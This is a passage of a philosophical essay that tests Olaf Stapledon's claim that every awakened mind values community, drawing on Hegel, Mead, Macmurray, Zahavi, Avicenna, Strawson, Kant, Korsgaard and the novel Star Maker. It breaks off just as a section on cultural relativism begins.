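The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) made the most famous argument of this kind in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *The Phenomenology of Spirit*. The argument takes up eight or nine pages, which *The Independence and Dependence of Self-Consciousness* (2009) calls perhaps the most-read section of any of his texts. Hegel begins by asserting that a self-conscious being fully exists as one only when another self-conscious being acknowledges it, then tells a story about two such beings who meet.

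In Hegel's account, before two beings meet, each has dealt only with things it desires. A creature that eats a fish proves in a way that it is independent and the fish is not, but that proof is gone once the fish is eaten. When the two beings meet, each is certain of itself and at first takes the other for one more object. Hegel thought this self-certainty was not yet truth, because nothing outside the being confirmed it.

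Each of Hegel's fighters therefore wants the other to acknowledge it as a free being and not merely a living body. To show that it is not tied to its body, each risks its life and tries to kill the other. If one succeeds, the fight has been useless, because the survivor has shown that it was willing to risk its life, but the only one who could acknowledge this is dead. The fighters learn from this that life is as essential to them as freedom.

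The other possible ending is that one of them gives in because he would rather live. He becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes his master. The bondsman works on things and the master enjoys them, so the master no longer has the trouble of dealing with them himself.

### Why the master's victory fails him

The master wanted an independent being to confirm his own independence, but he has made a dependent of the person who now acknowledges him. A restaurant owner who orders his waiters to praise the soup has much the same problem, since they will call it delicious whatever it tastes like. Hegel held that recognition has to be mutual, because each side does its part only so far as the other does the same.

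The bondsman fares better than expected. His fear of death has shaken everything fixed in him, and service has taught him to hold back his own desires. Because he shapes things for someone else to consume, he makes objects that last, and in them he discovers that he has a "mind of his own". Hegel insisted that the fear is essential. If a craftsman has felt only slight anxiety, Hegel considered any independence he shows mere stubbornness.

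Hegel derives the need for recognition from the concepts of self-consciousness and recognition, not from observing people. But the two fighters in his struggle for recognition are certain of themselves before either acknowledges the other. They need recognition to confirm that certainty and to make their independence a fact for others as well as for themselves. That is much more than knowing oneself as a subject of experience, so the argument leaves open whether a solitary being could have that knowledge.

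A further difficulty is that nobody treats Hegel's bondsman as an equal, yet he comes to know himself through fear and work. A solitary creature that barely escaped an earthquake and then built itself a shelter would have learned much of the same. Hegel could reply that the bondsman has also seen, in the master, a being that exists for its own sake, while the solitary creature has not. That may be so, but seeing such a being is less than being recognized by one.

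### Mead on seeing oneself as others do

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gives a more down-to-earth account in *Mind Self and Society* (1934). The book, a compilation of students' notes and unpublished manuscripts, appeared after his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*.

Mead used "self" to mean something that can be an object to itself. Having a body is not enough. We can see our feet but not our backs, and a person running from a pursuer may be so intent on escaping that he is not aware of himself at all. In *Mind Self and Society*, Mead also argued that a creature can feel its own body without thinking of the feelings as its own, just as people sometimes take a depressed mood for a gloomy day until they remember they are prone to such moods. The puzzle is how anyone gets far enough outside himself to become an object in his own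 experience.

Mead answered that we adopt other people's attitudes towards us. Speech makes this possible because speakers hear themselves. For example, someone who has begun to say something unpleasant may realise that it is cruel and stop, responding to his own words as his listener would have. For Mead, thinking is the same conversation carried on in private. EBSCO's *George Herbert Mead* describes two stages in a child's progress. In play, the child takes the part of one person at a time, such as a shopkeeper. In an organised game, she has to keep in mind what all the players expect of her. Mead called this combined attitude the "generalized other".

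Mead did not think that the group dictates everything a person does. He distinguished the "me", the self we build from others' attitudes, from the "I", which reacts to the "me". He thought a person could even defy everyone they know, but only by appealing to a larger community, including people of the past and future, that would take their side.

Mead said that we cannot conceive of a self arising outside social experience, and EBSCO quotes the sociologist George Ritzer, who takes him to mean that this is logically impossible. But Mead's reason was that he knew of no behaviour other than language in which an individual becomes an object to himself, and somebody else might find an exception. Suppose the recluse under the ice notices that it misjudges distances when it is tired, and begins to allow for the error. It is treating itself as one of the things it has to understand, although nobody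 has told it that it is clumsy. Mead could answer that the recluse would need something like language to keep track of its faults, but he would then have to show that no creature could develop such a thing alone. Otherwise, his evidence supports only a causal claim about human children.

Mead also made two concessions that his followers sometimes overlook. He allowed that there might be a single self in the universe, if "self" means only a certain feeling of being conscious. He also thought that although we need others to become selves, a self can provide its own company once it has formed. In *Mind Self and Society*, he imagined a person in solitary confinement for life who "still has himself as a companion", though he added that everyone inevitably looks for an audience.

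George Herbert Mead did not think that taking other people's attitudes makes us care about them. In *Mind, Self, and Society*, where he compares human societies with those of ants and pack animals, he wrote that self-consciousness can lead either to self-assertion or to devotion to the community. Someone who knows what his neighbours expect can use that knowledge to do what they want or to fight them.

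### Macmurray on "You and I"

The Scottish philosopher John Macmurray (1891–1976) went further in *Persons in Relation* (1961), based on lectures he gave in Glasgow in 1953 and 1954. In its opening chapter, *The Field of the Personal*, he complained that modern philosophers begin with a solitary thinker and then cannot prove that anyone else exists, and he found it comical that they discuss this problem with one another.

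Macmurray began instead with action. Anyone who acts meets resistance, which both limits and supports the action. We know that we exist and that something else does because we are pushing against it. He concluded that the idea of an isolated agent contradicts itself. He then claimed that what the agent depends on must be personal, so persons exist only in relation to one another.

The second claim does not follow from the first. In *Persons in Relation (Vol. II of 'The Form of the Personal')*, a summary of the book, Edwards illustrates the need for resistance and support with the ground under our feet. But the ground is not a person, and the recluse has water to push against. To show that the agent also needs another person, Macmurray turned to newborn babies in his second chapter, *Mother and Child*.

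Macmurray defined an instinct as an unlearned adaptation to one's surroundings, and argued that human babies have none. A lapwing chick still breaking out of its shell will stop moving when its mother gives a danger call, but a baby can do no more than express comfort and discomfort. This helps it only if somebody understands and acts. He called this impulse to communicate the baby's one adaptation to the world. By "mother" he meant whoever looks after the child, and he noted that a man with a feeding bottle could learn to do this as well as a woman. The baby's wants and the mother's intentions make up a single life, and he concluded that the unit of the personal is "You and I" rather than "I" alone.

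This argument draws a conceptual conclusion from a biological fact about one species, the helplessness of human babies. A being that hatches able to feed itself does not need anyone to think for it. Macmurray might say that such a being would be an animal and not a person, however clever it became, but he would need a reason that did not depend on the helplessness of human babies.

Macmurray comes closer than Hegel or Mead to claiming that persons value one another for their own sake. He pointed out that babies gurgle and smile when someone holds them, although the mother could tell that all was well just from the crying having stopped. He saw no practical purpose in the gurgling and smiling, so he inferred that mother and child enjoy the relation for itself. But smiling may well have a purpose, since parents probably take more trouble over a baby that delights them. Edwards asks how Macmurray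 could know such things about infants. Even if the baby enjoys its mother's company for its own sake, it doesn't thereby value her as a person, since it probably has no idea yet that she has experiences.

### A self that comes before society

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks that one kind of self doesn't depend on other people. Higgins (2020), in *The We in Me*, explains that this "minimal self" is the awareness of being conscious that comes with every experience. When I taste coffee, the taste is there for me, whether or not I think about being the one tasting it. Zahavi calls this "for-me-ness". It doesn't require language, childhood memories or any opinion about what one is like.

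Zahavi agrees that others contribute a great deal afterwards. In *The Interpersonal Self* (2015), he described a further dimension of selfhood, which arises when we experience other people's attitudes towards us and adopt them. A small girl dancing for a visitor who hears him laugh may suddenly see her dance as he does, and run behind the sofa. Zahavi thinks this begins before children can talk, so unlike Mead's self, it does not depend on language.

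He also reverses the usual order of dependence between selves and relationships. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being We*, a review of his 2025 book, reports his view that the minimal self is a necessary feature of any relation between subjects. The University of Copenhagen's *Selfhood is a precondition for true community* (2025) makes a related argument about groups. Someone may belong to a nation or a family by birth but is not part of a "we" until they identify with it, which requires a self to do the identifying.

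A person seems to need some self-awareness before he can learn about himself from others. A waiter overhears a diner say that the waiter who spilled the soup is a fool. He learns what she thinks of him only if he knows that he spilled it. Without any self-awareness, he could hear many people's opinions and never discover that any of them concerned him. Mead might reply that an infant begins by hearing its own cry and responding to it, before it can grasp opinions, and that a sense of self could build up gradually from many such responses. But this account depends largely on the infant hearing the cry as its own, and a creature might manage that by itself.

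In *Sociality and the minimal self*, Bower objects that a wholly asocial minimal self makes it hard to understand how the self is one thing. If my awareness of tasting coffee owes nothing to others, while my sense of being shy owes nearly everything to them, we need to explain why both belong to a single self. Bower also thinks Zahavi's view of what it could mean for a self to be social is too narrow.

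Zahavi and Mead disagree less than their shared use of the word "self" suggests. Mead granted that feelings could exist without society, and Zahavi grants that we come to see ourselves through others' eyes. But Zahavi holds that a pain is always somebody's from the start, while Mead thought it could be present in experience before anyone had claimed it. This dispute matters to the universality claim only if a minimal self is enough to make a person. If it is, newborns are persons, and a person need not value anyone. If it isn't, Zahavi can be right about pain and we may still need others to become persons.

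### The flying man

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (about 980–1037) imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown and with a sound mind. He floats in air that he cannot feel, his eyes are covered, and his limbs are spread so that none touches another. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed, although he could not affirm that he had arms, a heart or a brain, or that anything existed outside him.

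Avicenna used the flying man to draw attention to a difference between the soul and the body. The case is not strong evidence for that difference, since people can be aware of a thing without knowing what it consists of, as a child recognises water long before she hears of hydrogen. But the flying man also had no upbringing. If he is possible, self-awareness does not by its nature require a history among other people, and Mead could claim only that creatures who begin as babies happen to need one.

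The weak point of Avicenna's thought experiment is that the man has a sound adult mind from the beginning. Real adults owe much of theirs to other people, including the words in which they might think "I exist". If we take all of that away, it is hard to tell what is left. Mead would expect a bare experience that belongs to nobody in particular, while Zahavi would expect the man to experience it as his own. Anyone who tries to settle this by imagining the case will probably give the man an inner voice, in a language they themselves learnt from other people. Avicenna may have made the same mistake in reaching his verdict.

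### A world of sounds

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson asked in *Individuals* (1959) what a subject needs to distinguish itself from what is not itself. He imagined a being that has only ever experienced sounds. One of these, the master-sound, never stops, but its pitch varies, like the whistle of a faulty radio. Other sounds come and go as the pitch changes.

Dainton, in *Life without Space*, gives the example of the Beatles' song "Hey Jude". Suppose the song is loudest when the master-sound is at one pitch, fades as the pitch moves away in either direction, and comes back when the pitch returns. The hearer can move up and down the scale, and before long it might reasonably think that the song goes on playing at that pitch when it is not there to listen. It would then have acquired the idea of something that exists apart from its own experience, without space and without meeting anyone.

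Strawson then considered how the hearer might discover other hearers. He gave each one a voice and its own master-sound, with a distinctive timbre that others could hear only at about the same pitch. But he soon dropped the fantasy because he found it tedious and hard to work out clearly. In the next chapter, he argued that nobody can think of experiences as his own unless he can also think of other subjects as having them. If the words "in pain" could not apply to anyone but me, I would have no use for the thought that *I* am in pain.

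Strawson's requirement is conceptual and would apply to minds of any kind, but it concerns only what a being must be able to think. An only child can have the idea of a sister, and a solitary hearer could perhaps have the idea of another hearer and wonder all its life whether one existed. The requirement does not imply that the hearer has a companion or wants one.

Stapledon had invented worlds of sound two decades earlier in *Star Maker*, where creatures made of musical tones live in societies and practise a kind of philosophy. Dainton thinks the novel may have influenced Strawson, although Strawson twice told the philosopher Stephen Clark that he had never read Stapledon. A different universe in the novel bears more directly on whether persons need other persons. Its creatures have no effect on one another. Each perceives an illusory but reliable world of its own, which it fills with imaginary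 people.

Such a creature could learn from its imaginary mother that it was careless, and from its imaginary friends that it was funny. It could acquire a self in the way Mead described without ever meeting another person. The imaginary people may not need minds of their own for this to work, since people in dreams can surprise and embarrass the dreamer. If the case is possible, a person needs at most the appearance of others. Stapledon did not say whether these creatures were persons, but if they were, personality does not strictly require community.

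### A lighthouse keeper and a general

Suppose Mead is nevertheless right that nobody becomes a person alone. A woman grows up with six brothers and sisters, and at thirty she takes a job tending a lighthouse on a rock. She learned from her family to see herself as others see her, and twenty years later she still hears her mother's voice when she leaves a cup unwashed. But she is glad when the monthly supply boat leaves, and she has no interest in how anyone ashore is getting on.

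The lighthouse keeper needed others to become a person but values none of them for their own sake. This is not a contradiction, because a being may no longer need what it needed at the start of its life. Every adult once needed a womb, but nobody concludes that adults must value wombs for their own sake.

The keeper might not remain a person on her rock. If people who lived alone for decades gradually lost track of who they were, that would be evidence that human beings go on needing company. She would then have a reason to invite the boatman in for tea once a month, just as a sailor on a long voyage has a reason to eat oranges. But company would have only instrumental value for her, as protection against losing her mind.

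The keeper is a harder case for Stapledon than the recluse. His defender can use Hegel or Mead to argue that the recluse would never become self-aware, so its indifference shows nothing about self-aware persons. That argument doesn't apply to the keeper, because she has lived both ways, as Mill required of his judges, and she may describe her brothers and sisters more accurately than they describe one another. Stapledon could still suggest that she has a wound or an obsession, but this would need evidence.

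A retired general has the opposite problem. He gives a dinner every night because he hardly knows who he is without an audience, and an afternoon alone makes him frantic. He needs other people to remain the person he is, but only as listeners. If one guest cancels and another comes, he loses nothing as long as the new guest listens to his stories.

Macmurray described a slave owner in similar terms. The owner knows that the slave is a person and relies on qualities that only a person can have, such as honesty, but he makes these qualities serve his own purposes. Macmurray added that only a person can treat others impersonally. If so, someone can fail to value a particular person as a person and still be a person himself, though Macmurray would say that the owner must have had personal relations with somebody, if only as an infant.

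### Would the recognition of an equal be enough?

Stapledon could fill the gap with the premise that valuing others for their own sake is part of being a person, but he would then be assuming what he set out to show. The keeper and the general would not count as persons, and the only reason would be that they care about nobody.

Hegel seems to offer something better. The master's victory fails because he takes recognition from a being he has made dependent. If recognition counts only when it comes from a free equal, then whoever needs it has to treat at least one other being as free and equal. For example, suppose a mathematician has proved a theorem that only one other living person can follow. She may enjoy her neighbours' praise, but she learns nothing from it about whether the proof is right. She needs the other person to confirm it, and his agreement is worth having only if he is free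 to disagree, so bribing or threatening him would defeat her purpose.

This result matters because it gives her a reason to protect his independence even when it is inconvenient. But she may not care about him otherwise. If she heard that he was dying, she might hope only that he would finish reading first. She can respect his judgement and need his freedom while valuing him purely as a means.

Hegel could answer that his beings want each other to acknowledge them as free and self-conscious, not just as good at mathematics. But "acknowledge" is ambiguous in much the same way as "seeing others as fully real". If it means accepting that someone has a mind and will of his own, two duellists can fully acknowledge each other and still shoot. If it means valuing him for his own sake, mutual acknowledgement comes very close to what Stapledon called community. Hegel would have to show that self-awareness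 requires acknowledgement in this richer sense, but his two fighters were already certain of themselves without it.

Love fits the richer sense better than confirmation does. Someone who wants others to love him, and not just to confirm that he exists or that his proof is sound, usually wants that love from people he already cares about. Devotion from a person who means nothing to him may only embarrass him. A being with this wish would probably have to value others to satisfy it. Most people have the wish, but the keeper does not, and neither Hegel nor Mead gives a reason why every self-aware being should have it.

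Even a being that needed equals might need very few. The citizens of ancient Athens could acknowledge one another as free men while keeping slaves. Hegel's master could likewise seek recognition from other masters, and he would then have no need to free the bondsman. Stapledon wanted a community that would ultimately include all personal beings, among them many whose recognition is of no use to anyone. A man who valued others only for their recognition would have no reason to keep visiting a friend who could no longer recognise anybody because of dementia.

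## The case for kinship among different kinds of conscious beings

Many people would keep visiting a brother who no longer knew them, and might explain it only by saying that he is their brother. Stapledon thought something like this relation exists between beings of different species, and even of different worlds. If all conscious beings were kin, caring about strangers would need no more explanation than caring about a brother. But "kin" can't mean members of one family here, and writers who claim such a kinship have variously based it on common descent, shared reason, a shared capacity for things to go well or badly for them, or a shared ideal.

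### Who is kin to whom

J. Howard Moore (1862–1916), an American zoologist and schoolteacher, based his case for kinship on common descent. In *The Universal Kinship* (1906), he argued that all the inhabitants of the Earth are related physically, mentally and morally. He meant physical kinship literally, since evolution implies that humans and horses share ancestors. He concluded that the golden rule applies to horses and squirrels too.

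Common descent includes every living thing on Earth, even an oak tree, which probably has no experiences, and excludes any being whose ancestors began elsewhere. In the discussion after Stapledon's 1948 lecture, one speaker wondered whether life on Earth had originally come from Mars. Martians would be related to us only if it had. It would be strange if we needed the answer to know whether to help a Martian in pain. Moore also relied on evidence that animals feel and think much as we do, and this part of his case matters more. Kicking a horse is wrong because the horse feels pain, and we have good reason to believe it does because its nerves developed from the same beginnings as ours.

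Immanuel Kant based moral community on reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a "kingdom of ends", a union of rational beings under common laws that each both makes and obeys, where nobody treats anyone merely as a means. Kant meant rational beings of any kind, and thirty years earlier he had written about the possible inhabitants of other planets. The kingdom therefore includes any alien that can act on principles, but it excludes nonhuman animals such as horses. Kant opposed cruelty to animals largely because he thought it makes people harder towards one another.

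In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard revised Kant's position on animals. She argues that when people treat their own good as worth pursuing, they do so simply as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and that they must then regard other such creatures as ends too. Animals qualify because they find their own condition pleasant or unpleasant. Plants don't, because they can flourish or wither but experience neither. The argument therefore covers colts, newborns and any alien that can suffer, but perhaps not Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans, who have goals but never feel anything as good or bad. The step from valuing one's own good to regarding others as ends resembles Nagel's argument for altruism and is open to the same reply, since a selfish man can ask why a horse's pain gives him a reason to do anything.

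Stapledon based kinship on a shared ideal. The strangest creatures in his lecture, humans bred for the giant planets, show this most clearly. To carry a full-sized brain in such strong gravity, they might have to walk on four legs with their heads pushed far back, and use two or three trunks with finger-like ends instead of hands. R. A. Smith could feel little kinship with them. Although they would be our descendants, Stapledon's reply appealed to fundamental values, not descent. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, quotes an archived text on world citizenship in which Stapledon explained that he was loyal to humanity because it was the best thing he knew, not because it was his species, and that he would put Martians first if they arrived and proved better.

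The table shows which of four beings would count as kin to an ordinary human adult on each ground. The alien Caligula, like Gibbard's Caligula, understands suffering perfectly and wants as much of it as possible.

| Ground of kinship | A colt | A newborn baby | The recluse under the ice | An alien Caligula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Shared reason | No | Not yet | Yes, if it can act on principles | Yes |
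| Things can go well or badly for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared ideal | No | Not yet | No | No |

Kinship requires shared values only if it rests on a shared ideal. A mosquito and the man it bites have a common ancestor but no common aim. A fox and a hen can both fare well or badly, and what is good for the fox is often bad for the hen. Kant's kingdom of ends doesn't require shared values either, although its members live under one moral law. Kant said that to think of the kingdom we must set aside the content of people's private ends. He also thought that the law binds all rational beings whether or not they care about it, so a habitual liar is still subject to it.

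Moore, Kant and Korsgaard give us reasons to care about an alien, but no reason to expect that the alien would care about us. They could therefore all be right about kinship even if the universality claim were false.

Wanting the same thing isn't enough for kinship either. Kant's example is King Francis I of France, who said that he and his brother the Emperor Charles wanted the same thing, Milan. Stapledon's ideal avoids this problem only if those who hold it want community for everyone. Two tribes that each value fellowship among their own members have, in one sense, exactly the same values, but they may still despise each other.

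### A passage attributed to Stapledon

The quotation website Quotewise attributes to Stapledon, without a source, a passage about "an essential underlying kinship and identity in all possible kinds of conscious being". The passage is not in the 1948 lecture or the 1944 address, so it is safest to describe it as attributed to him until someone finds the original. It sounds like him and contains his unusual phrase "personality-in-community".

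An unidentified writer claimed that as conscious beings grow mentally, they recognise that the ideal must embrace all conscious beings, however foreign, and not only their own kin, tribe, nation or species. He thought that the desire to fulfil this ideal probably plays a very large part in the universe. He allowed that the forms it takes on other worlds might be "utterly alien" to us, but then withdrew "utterly" because of the underlying kinship.

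Using the passage as evidence for the universality claim would be a mistake, because the writer said the kinship exists "if these arguments are correct", and the quotation leaves the arguments out. He was also more cautious in one respect than Stapledon in the lecture, since a desire could play a very large part in the universe without being present in every developed mind.

In another respect he claimed more than the lecture, which covers only beings who have reached a certain level of awareness. "All possible kinds of conscious being" includes colts and wasps. One could connect the two claims by supposing that every conscious being starts with the potential to develop the ideal. This is plausible for a newborn baby, who will probably come to value friendship, but there is no sign that a wasp develops towards anything of the kind as it grows.

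The passage is most useful for distinguishing the beings who hold an ideal from the beings it covers, though its writer did not name this distinction. He described an ideal that only advanced beings recognise but that embraces all conscious beings. Similarly, a doctor's oath covers patients who have never heard of it, including those who arrive at the hospital unconscious.

### The colt and the hedge

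Stapledon's own example of felt kinship, in the 1944 address, was with a colt that had been eating his hedge. He said that he stared at it and silently called it "Thou", the philosopher Martin Buber's word for encountering another being as a subject and not as a thing. Stapledon saw the colt and himself as brothers in evolution. Yet in the 1948 lecture he said that when John really loves Jane he does "what no beast can do". He attributed the social life of animals to herding.

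He had not changed his mind between 1944 and 1948. In the address that described the colt, he contrasted human compassion with that of a mother dog, who is distressed when her pups are but has no insight into them as conscious beings, and may eat them out of jealousy. He felt akin to the colt, even though he thought it looked back at him with cold resentment. He gave two reasons, that they shared a common ancestry and that both were at the mercy of forces they didn't understand, and neither requires the colt to love anyone.

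He also felt kinship with the flies bothering the colt, and with the hedge, the wind, the sun and the stars he couldn't see. The feeling may have been good to have, but because a person can feel it even toward the wind, it is poor evidence that something has a mind.

Stapledon's denial that animals love may be too sweeping. The colt he described had an inseparable companion, and the two liked to stand head to tail so that each could use the other's tail to keep flies off its face. He attributed this to the herd impulse and some mutual convenience. But suppose a farmer sold one colt and replaced it with another whose tail was just as good. If the remaining colt ignored the newcomer and spent three days calling at the gate, it was attached to one particular horse, which neither convenience nor a liking for company would explain. It still might not understand that its companion had experiences.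 Such an attachment falls short of what John feels for Jane but is more than herding, so it fits neither of Stapledon's two categories.

Whether the kinship covers all conscious beings or only developed ones depends on what we base it on. If it requires a shared ideal, it excludes the colt. Stapledon didn't expect the colt's descendants to join later, either. When someone in the lecture audience suggested adapting animals to live on other planets, he answered that bringing them up to our level would be too great a task. He cited Huxley's opinion that every other species was already too specialised to develop human intelligence.

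The ideal can cover the colt even though the colt does not hold it. Stapledon thought that any need, considered by itself, calls for espousal, and the colt had needs. But kinship is mutual, and I can take responsibility for a colt that takes none for me. "Kinship" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this relation, and "care" would be more accurate.

Stapledon did not object to members of other species as such. In *Sirius*, published in the same year as the address about the colt, a dog with a human-level mind grows up beside a girl called Plaxy, and their bond becomes the most important thing in his life. He can share it with her because of how his mind has developed. Korsgaard's ground for kinship includes Sirius, Plaxy and the colt, but it implies nothing about whether they all value growth or community.

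### A commonwealth of worlds

Stapledon thought that beings could share an ideal without being much alike, and that their differences made community worth having. In the lecture, he proposed that the planets become what he called a commonwealth of worlds. He thought that if people found intelligent beings on a planet, they should do their utmost to see things from those beings' point of view and co-operate with them. He considered it more likely that the planets were empty, in which case people might settle them with races bred to suit each one.

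A race bred for the heat of Venus would have different needs, face different dangers and notice different things from one bred for the cold, thin air of Mars. Each would form its own picture of the universe. Stapledon thought that by sharing these pictures, all the races could reach levels of mental development that none of them could yet imagine. He compared this to a really satisfactory marriage, in which husband and wife are as different as possible but each has enough imagination to share the other's interests.

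He also compared it to the division between America and Russia in 1948. He believed each side's system of thought and values contained an important truth the other ignored. He thought that if they avoided war and learned from each other, humanity might become wiser than if they had never disagreed.

When Jane teaches John to see colours, she adds to what he values without contradicting any of it, whereas the Americans and the Russians disagreed about what mattered. Stapledon called their views half-truths, which assumes a whole truth that both could accept. Some differences might go deeper. Suppose the race on Mars came to regard curiosity about other minds as a kind of trespass. With enough imagination, the people of Venus could understand why the Martians wanted to be left alone, but the better they understood it, the more reason they would have to stay away. So the diversity Stapledon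 welcomed has to occur among beings who already want community.

He seems to have seen that breeders could lose this by accident. He warned that anyone redesigning humans must know which features are expendable, such as teeth and hair, and which are indispensable. He listed good vision, manual dexterity, high intelligence and co-operativeness among the indispensable ones. If breeders must take care to preserve both intelligence and co-operativeness, they could presumably keep the first and lose the second. Stapledon could reply that the resulting race would be clever without being awake, but he would need evidence for this other than the race's unfriendliness.

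Arthur C. Clarke, who opened the discussion, thought a civilisation of even a dozen worlds would strain the human mind to its limit, and that a galactic one might be a thousand million times more complex. Such complexity need not prevent community altogether, since people in large cities also have friends. But the inhabitants of most worlds would know one another only through a few travellers and a lot of hearsay, as people in different countries do now.

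Crawford defends the commonwealth and thinks Stapledon's overall conclusions about colonising space are sound. On this view, the greatest benefit of colonisation would be more opportunity for human and post-human diversity, and for intellectual, aesthetic and spiritual development. He also credits Stapledon with seeing that people should aim for this development whether or not they ever leave the Earth.

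Crawford's two main criticisms are that Stapledon played down the scientific and economic motives that are more likely to drive exploration in the short term, and that he was too utopian in believing that humanity must unite before it can explore space. The second criticism is a little harsh, because Stapledon expected a divided humanity to race for the planets and feared that a war between America and Asia might spread to Mars. He thought humanity needed unity more to use the planets well than to reach them.

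One can consistently defend the commonwealth while doubting the universality claim. Most of the members Stapledon had in mind would be descended from human beings and could have been in touch with one another from the beginning. They could have inherited the ideal from us, so their agreement on it would not be surprising. Even if such a commonwealth flourished, it would be little evidence of what minds with a separate origin would value.

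### The worlds of *Star Maker*

Stapledon had to imagine minds with a separate origin, and he did so most fully in *Star Maker*, a novel published eleven years before the lecture. It opens with a man who has walked out at night onto a hill above his house. He thinks about his marriage, which he calls a "microcosm of true community", and compares himself and his wife to two trees whose trunks have grown together, distorting but also supporting each other. He asks whether the marriage proves that human beings are loving at heart, or that love is somehow basic to the cosmos. He decides that it proves neither, and is only an example of "one out of the many potentialities of existence".

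He looks at the stars and wonders whether the human search for wisdom and love is a local accident or part of a universal movement. The rest of the novel is an attempt to find out. He leaves his body and visits other worlds by entering the minds of their inhabitants, some of whom then travel with him. According to The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon’s Cosmology of Peace*, the novel tells the story of the universe three times, through the inhabitants of planets, through conscious stars, and through the conscious nebulae that existed before the stars.

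The example that best supports Stapledon's later claim is a world with two intelligent species, one like fish and the other like large spiders or crabs. They evolve in the same ocean and for a long time try to exterminate each other. Gradually they come to depend on each other, at first physically and then mentally. In the mature civilisation, each individual has a lifelong partner of the other species, as well as mates of its own kind. The partnership between the species almost collapses when the spider-like one, which is more dexterous and can live on land, builds an industry that the other cannot share. They repair the partnership and eventually become one of the wisest races in the galaxy.

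The case shows no obvious contradiction in a community of beings with very different bodies and talents. But Stapledon gave the two species strong reasons to form one, since they share an ocean and a history and depend on each other. If a tablet could provide everything an individual's body got from its partner, some pairs would stay together and some would probably separate. Only then could anyone tell which of them had valued their partners for their own sake. Beings from different planets would be in this position from the start, because they would never have needed each other.

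The stars in the novel are a harder case, because they and the peoples of the planets do not at first recognise each other as conscious. A star cares mainly about moving correctly in the dance of its galaxy. When some civilisations begin to push stars off course to travel, the stars erupt and burn up the planets around them. Once each side realises that the other has a mind, they find a way to live together. The two sides form a community despite having very different values, though Stapledon had already made the stars sociable among themselves.

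In a part of the novel called "The Tragedy of the Perverts", he also imagined worlds that achieve unity and great technical skill, then set out to impose their way of life on others. Some of the peaceful worlds they attack let themselves be destroyed because they believe that fighting back would ruin them spiritually. The invaders value fellowship, but only among themselves, which shows why the ideal has to include beings outside the community that holds it.

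Stapledon invented all of the novel's worlds, so the number that seek community is not evidence about real conscious beings. Even within the story, the narrator's evidence is biased, because at first he can enter only minds similar to his own, on worlds with troubles like Earth's. If a real explorer reported that every mind he had met shared his values, we would want to know whether he could have met minds that did not.

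### A creator who does not put love first

Long before the end, the travellers begin to suspect that whatever made the universe doesn't share their ideal. Quotewise's *Olaf Stapledon* includes a passage where they conclude that if the cosmos has a lord, his purpose in creating it is "alien, inhuman, dark". In another, the narrator has just seen that whole worlds of sensitive beings may perish for nothing, and it seems to him that "Hate must be the Star Maker".

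In the final vision, the minds of the surviving worlds have joined in a single cosmic mind, which briefly encounters its creator. The Star Maker has made one universe after another, each subtler than the last, and he studies and judges each before making the next. He is capable of love and pity, but he most values contemplating what he has made, and he takes a cruel delight in some of the horrors he sees. "Love was not absolute; contemplation was," the narrator reports, yet he finds himself worshipping the Star Maker.

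The Star Maker seems to be the kind of being that Stapledon called nonsense eleven years later, one that is far more conscious than any human yet permanently puts something else above community. He is harder to dismiss as perverted than Gibbard's Caligula, because perversion is supposed to narrow a mind's view of the world, and the Star Maker takes in entire universes.

A defender of the lecture can point out that *Star Maker* is a novel, and that describing such a creator doesn't show that one is possible. In the preface, Stapledon called his picture of the cosmos "ludicrously inadequate". He also wrote there that the spiritual life involves detachment from all private and social ends, but that it is a sham unless it leads people to serve humanity. By that standard, he would not have admired a person who contemplated suffering as the Star Maker does.

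The defender can also argue that the Star Maker has no equals. He meets only beings he has made, so he is nearly as alone as the recluse under the ice. If there is no true personality without true community, then perhaps he isn't a person. But he is supremely conscious. In the lecture, Stapledon said both that the ideal is implied in the nature of awakened consciousness and that it is involved in the nature of personality. If the Star Maker is awakened but not a person, these are different claims, and he is a counterexample to the first.

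The lecture has some of the same difficulty. In it, Stapledon said that the ultimate goal for all awakened beings was to express the cosmos in experience and creative action, which is very like what the Star Maker does when he experiences whole universes and creates more. Stapledon then described a community of worlds as "the more obvious way" of approaching this goal, which makes community sound like a route to awareness rather than part of its purpose. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds a similar idea in his 1929 book, which treats ecstasy as an intuition of the excellence of the cosmos. Throughout his career, then, something else competed with fellowship as the highest value.

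His concession that the universe might have a purpose indifferent to the spirit also affects the universality claim. If a purpose must belong to a conscious mind, he was allowing that a conscious mind greater than ours might not share our ideal. To avoid the inconsistency, he would have to say that a purpose can exist without anyone having it, or that this greater mind is not awakened in his sense.

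Canavan finds *Star Maker* "fundamentally depressive" because the problems that troubled Stapledon only grow as the story moves from one planet to empires and then to many universes. This seems right about how little comfort the novel offers. But beings can share an ideal even in a universe that doesn't comfort them, and most of the novel's mature minds below the creator do want community. The novel therefore undercuts the lecture only in its portrayal of the creator.

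On the hill at the end, the narrator chooses two lights to guide him, the small one of his marriage and the cold one of the stars, and doesn't try to derive either from the other. This is more modest than Stapledon's 1948 claim, and arguably easier to defend, since a marriage can be good whether or not every possible mind would think so. Stapledon was more modest still in his preface to *Last and First Men*, where he wrote that many of our most cherished ideals "would seem puerile to more developed minds". The word "many" leaves room for community to be an exception, but he gave no reason there for making it one.

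Stapledon could restrict the lecture's claim to beings who live among rough equals. The Star Maker would then be no objection, but the claim also wouldn't apply to a race that had outgrown us as far as we have outgrown the colt by the time it met us. Its members might share the ideal among themselves and feel compassion for us, as Stapledon did by his hedge, without thinking of us as partners. When someone at the lecture asked about meeting another race, he said that if a superior race turned the Earth into a reservation, humanity would lose the will to live.

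## The objection from cultural relativism

Stapledon expected beings from different planets to agree about the highest good, although people on Earth have never agreed about it. Societies have differed over whether to praise revenge or forgiveness, and over whether parents should choose whom their children marry. Cultural relativism is the view that values hold only relative to a culture, so that none is binding on all. If it is true, personality-in-community may be only the ideal of one Englishman in the 1940s who admired saints and socialists.

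### The argument from diversity

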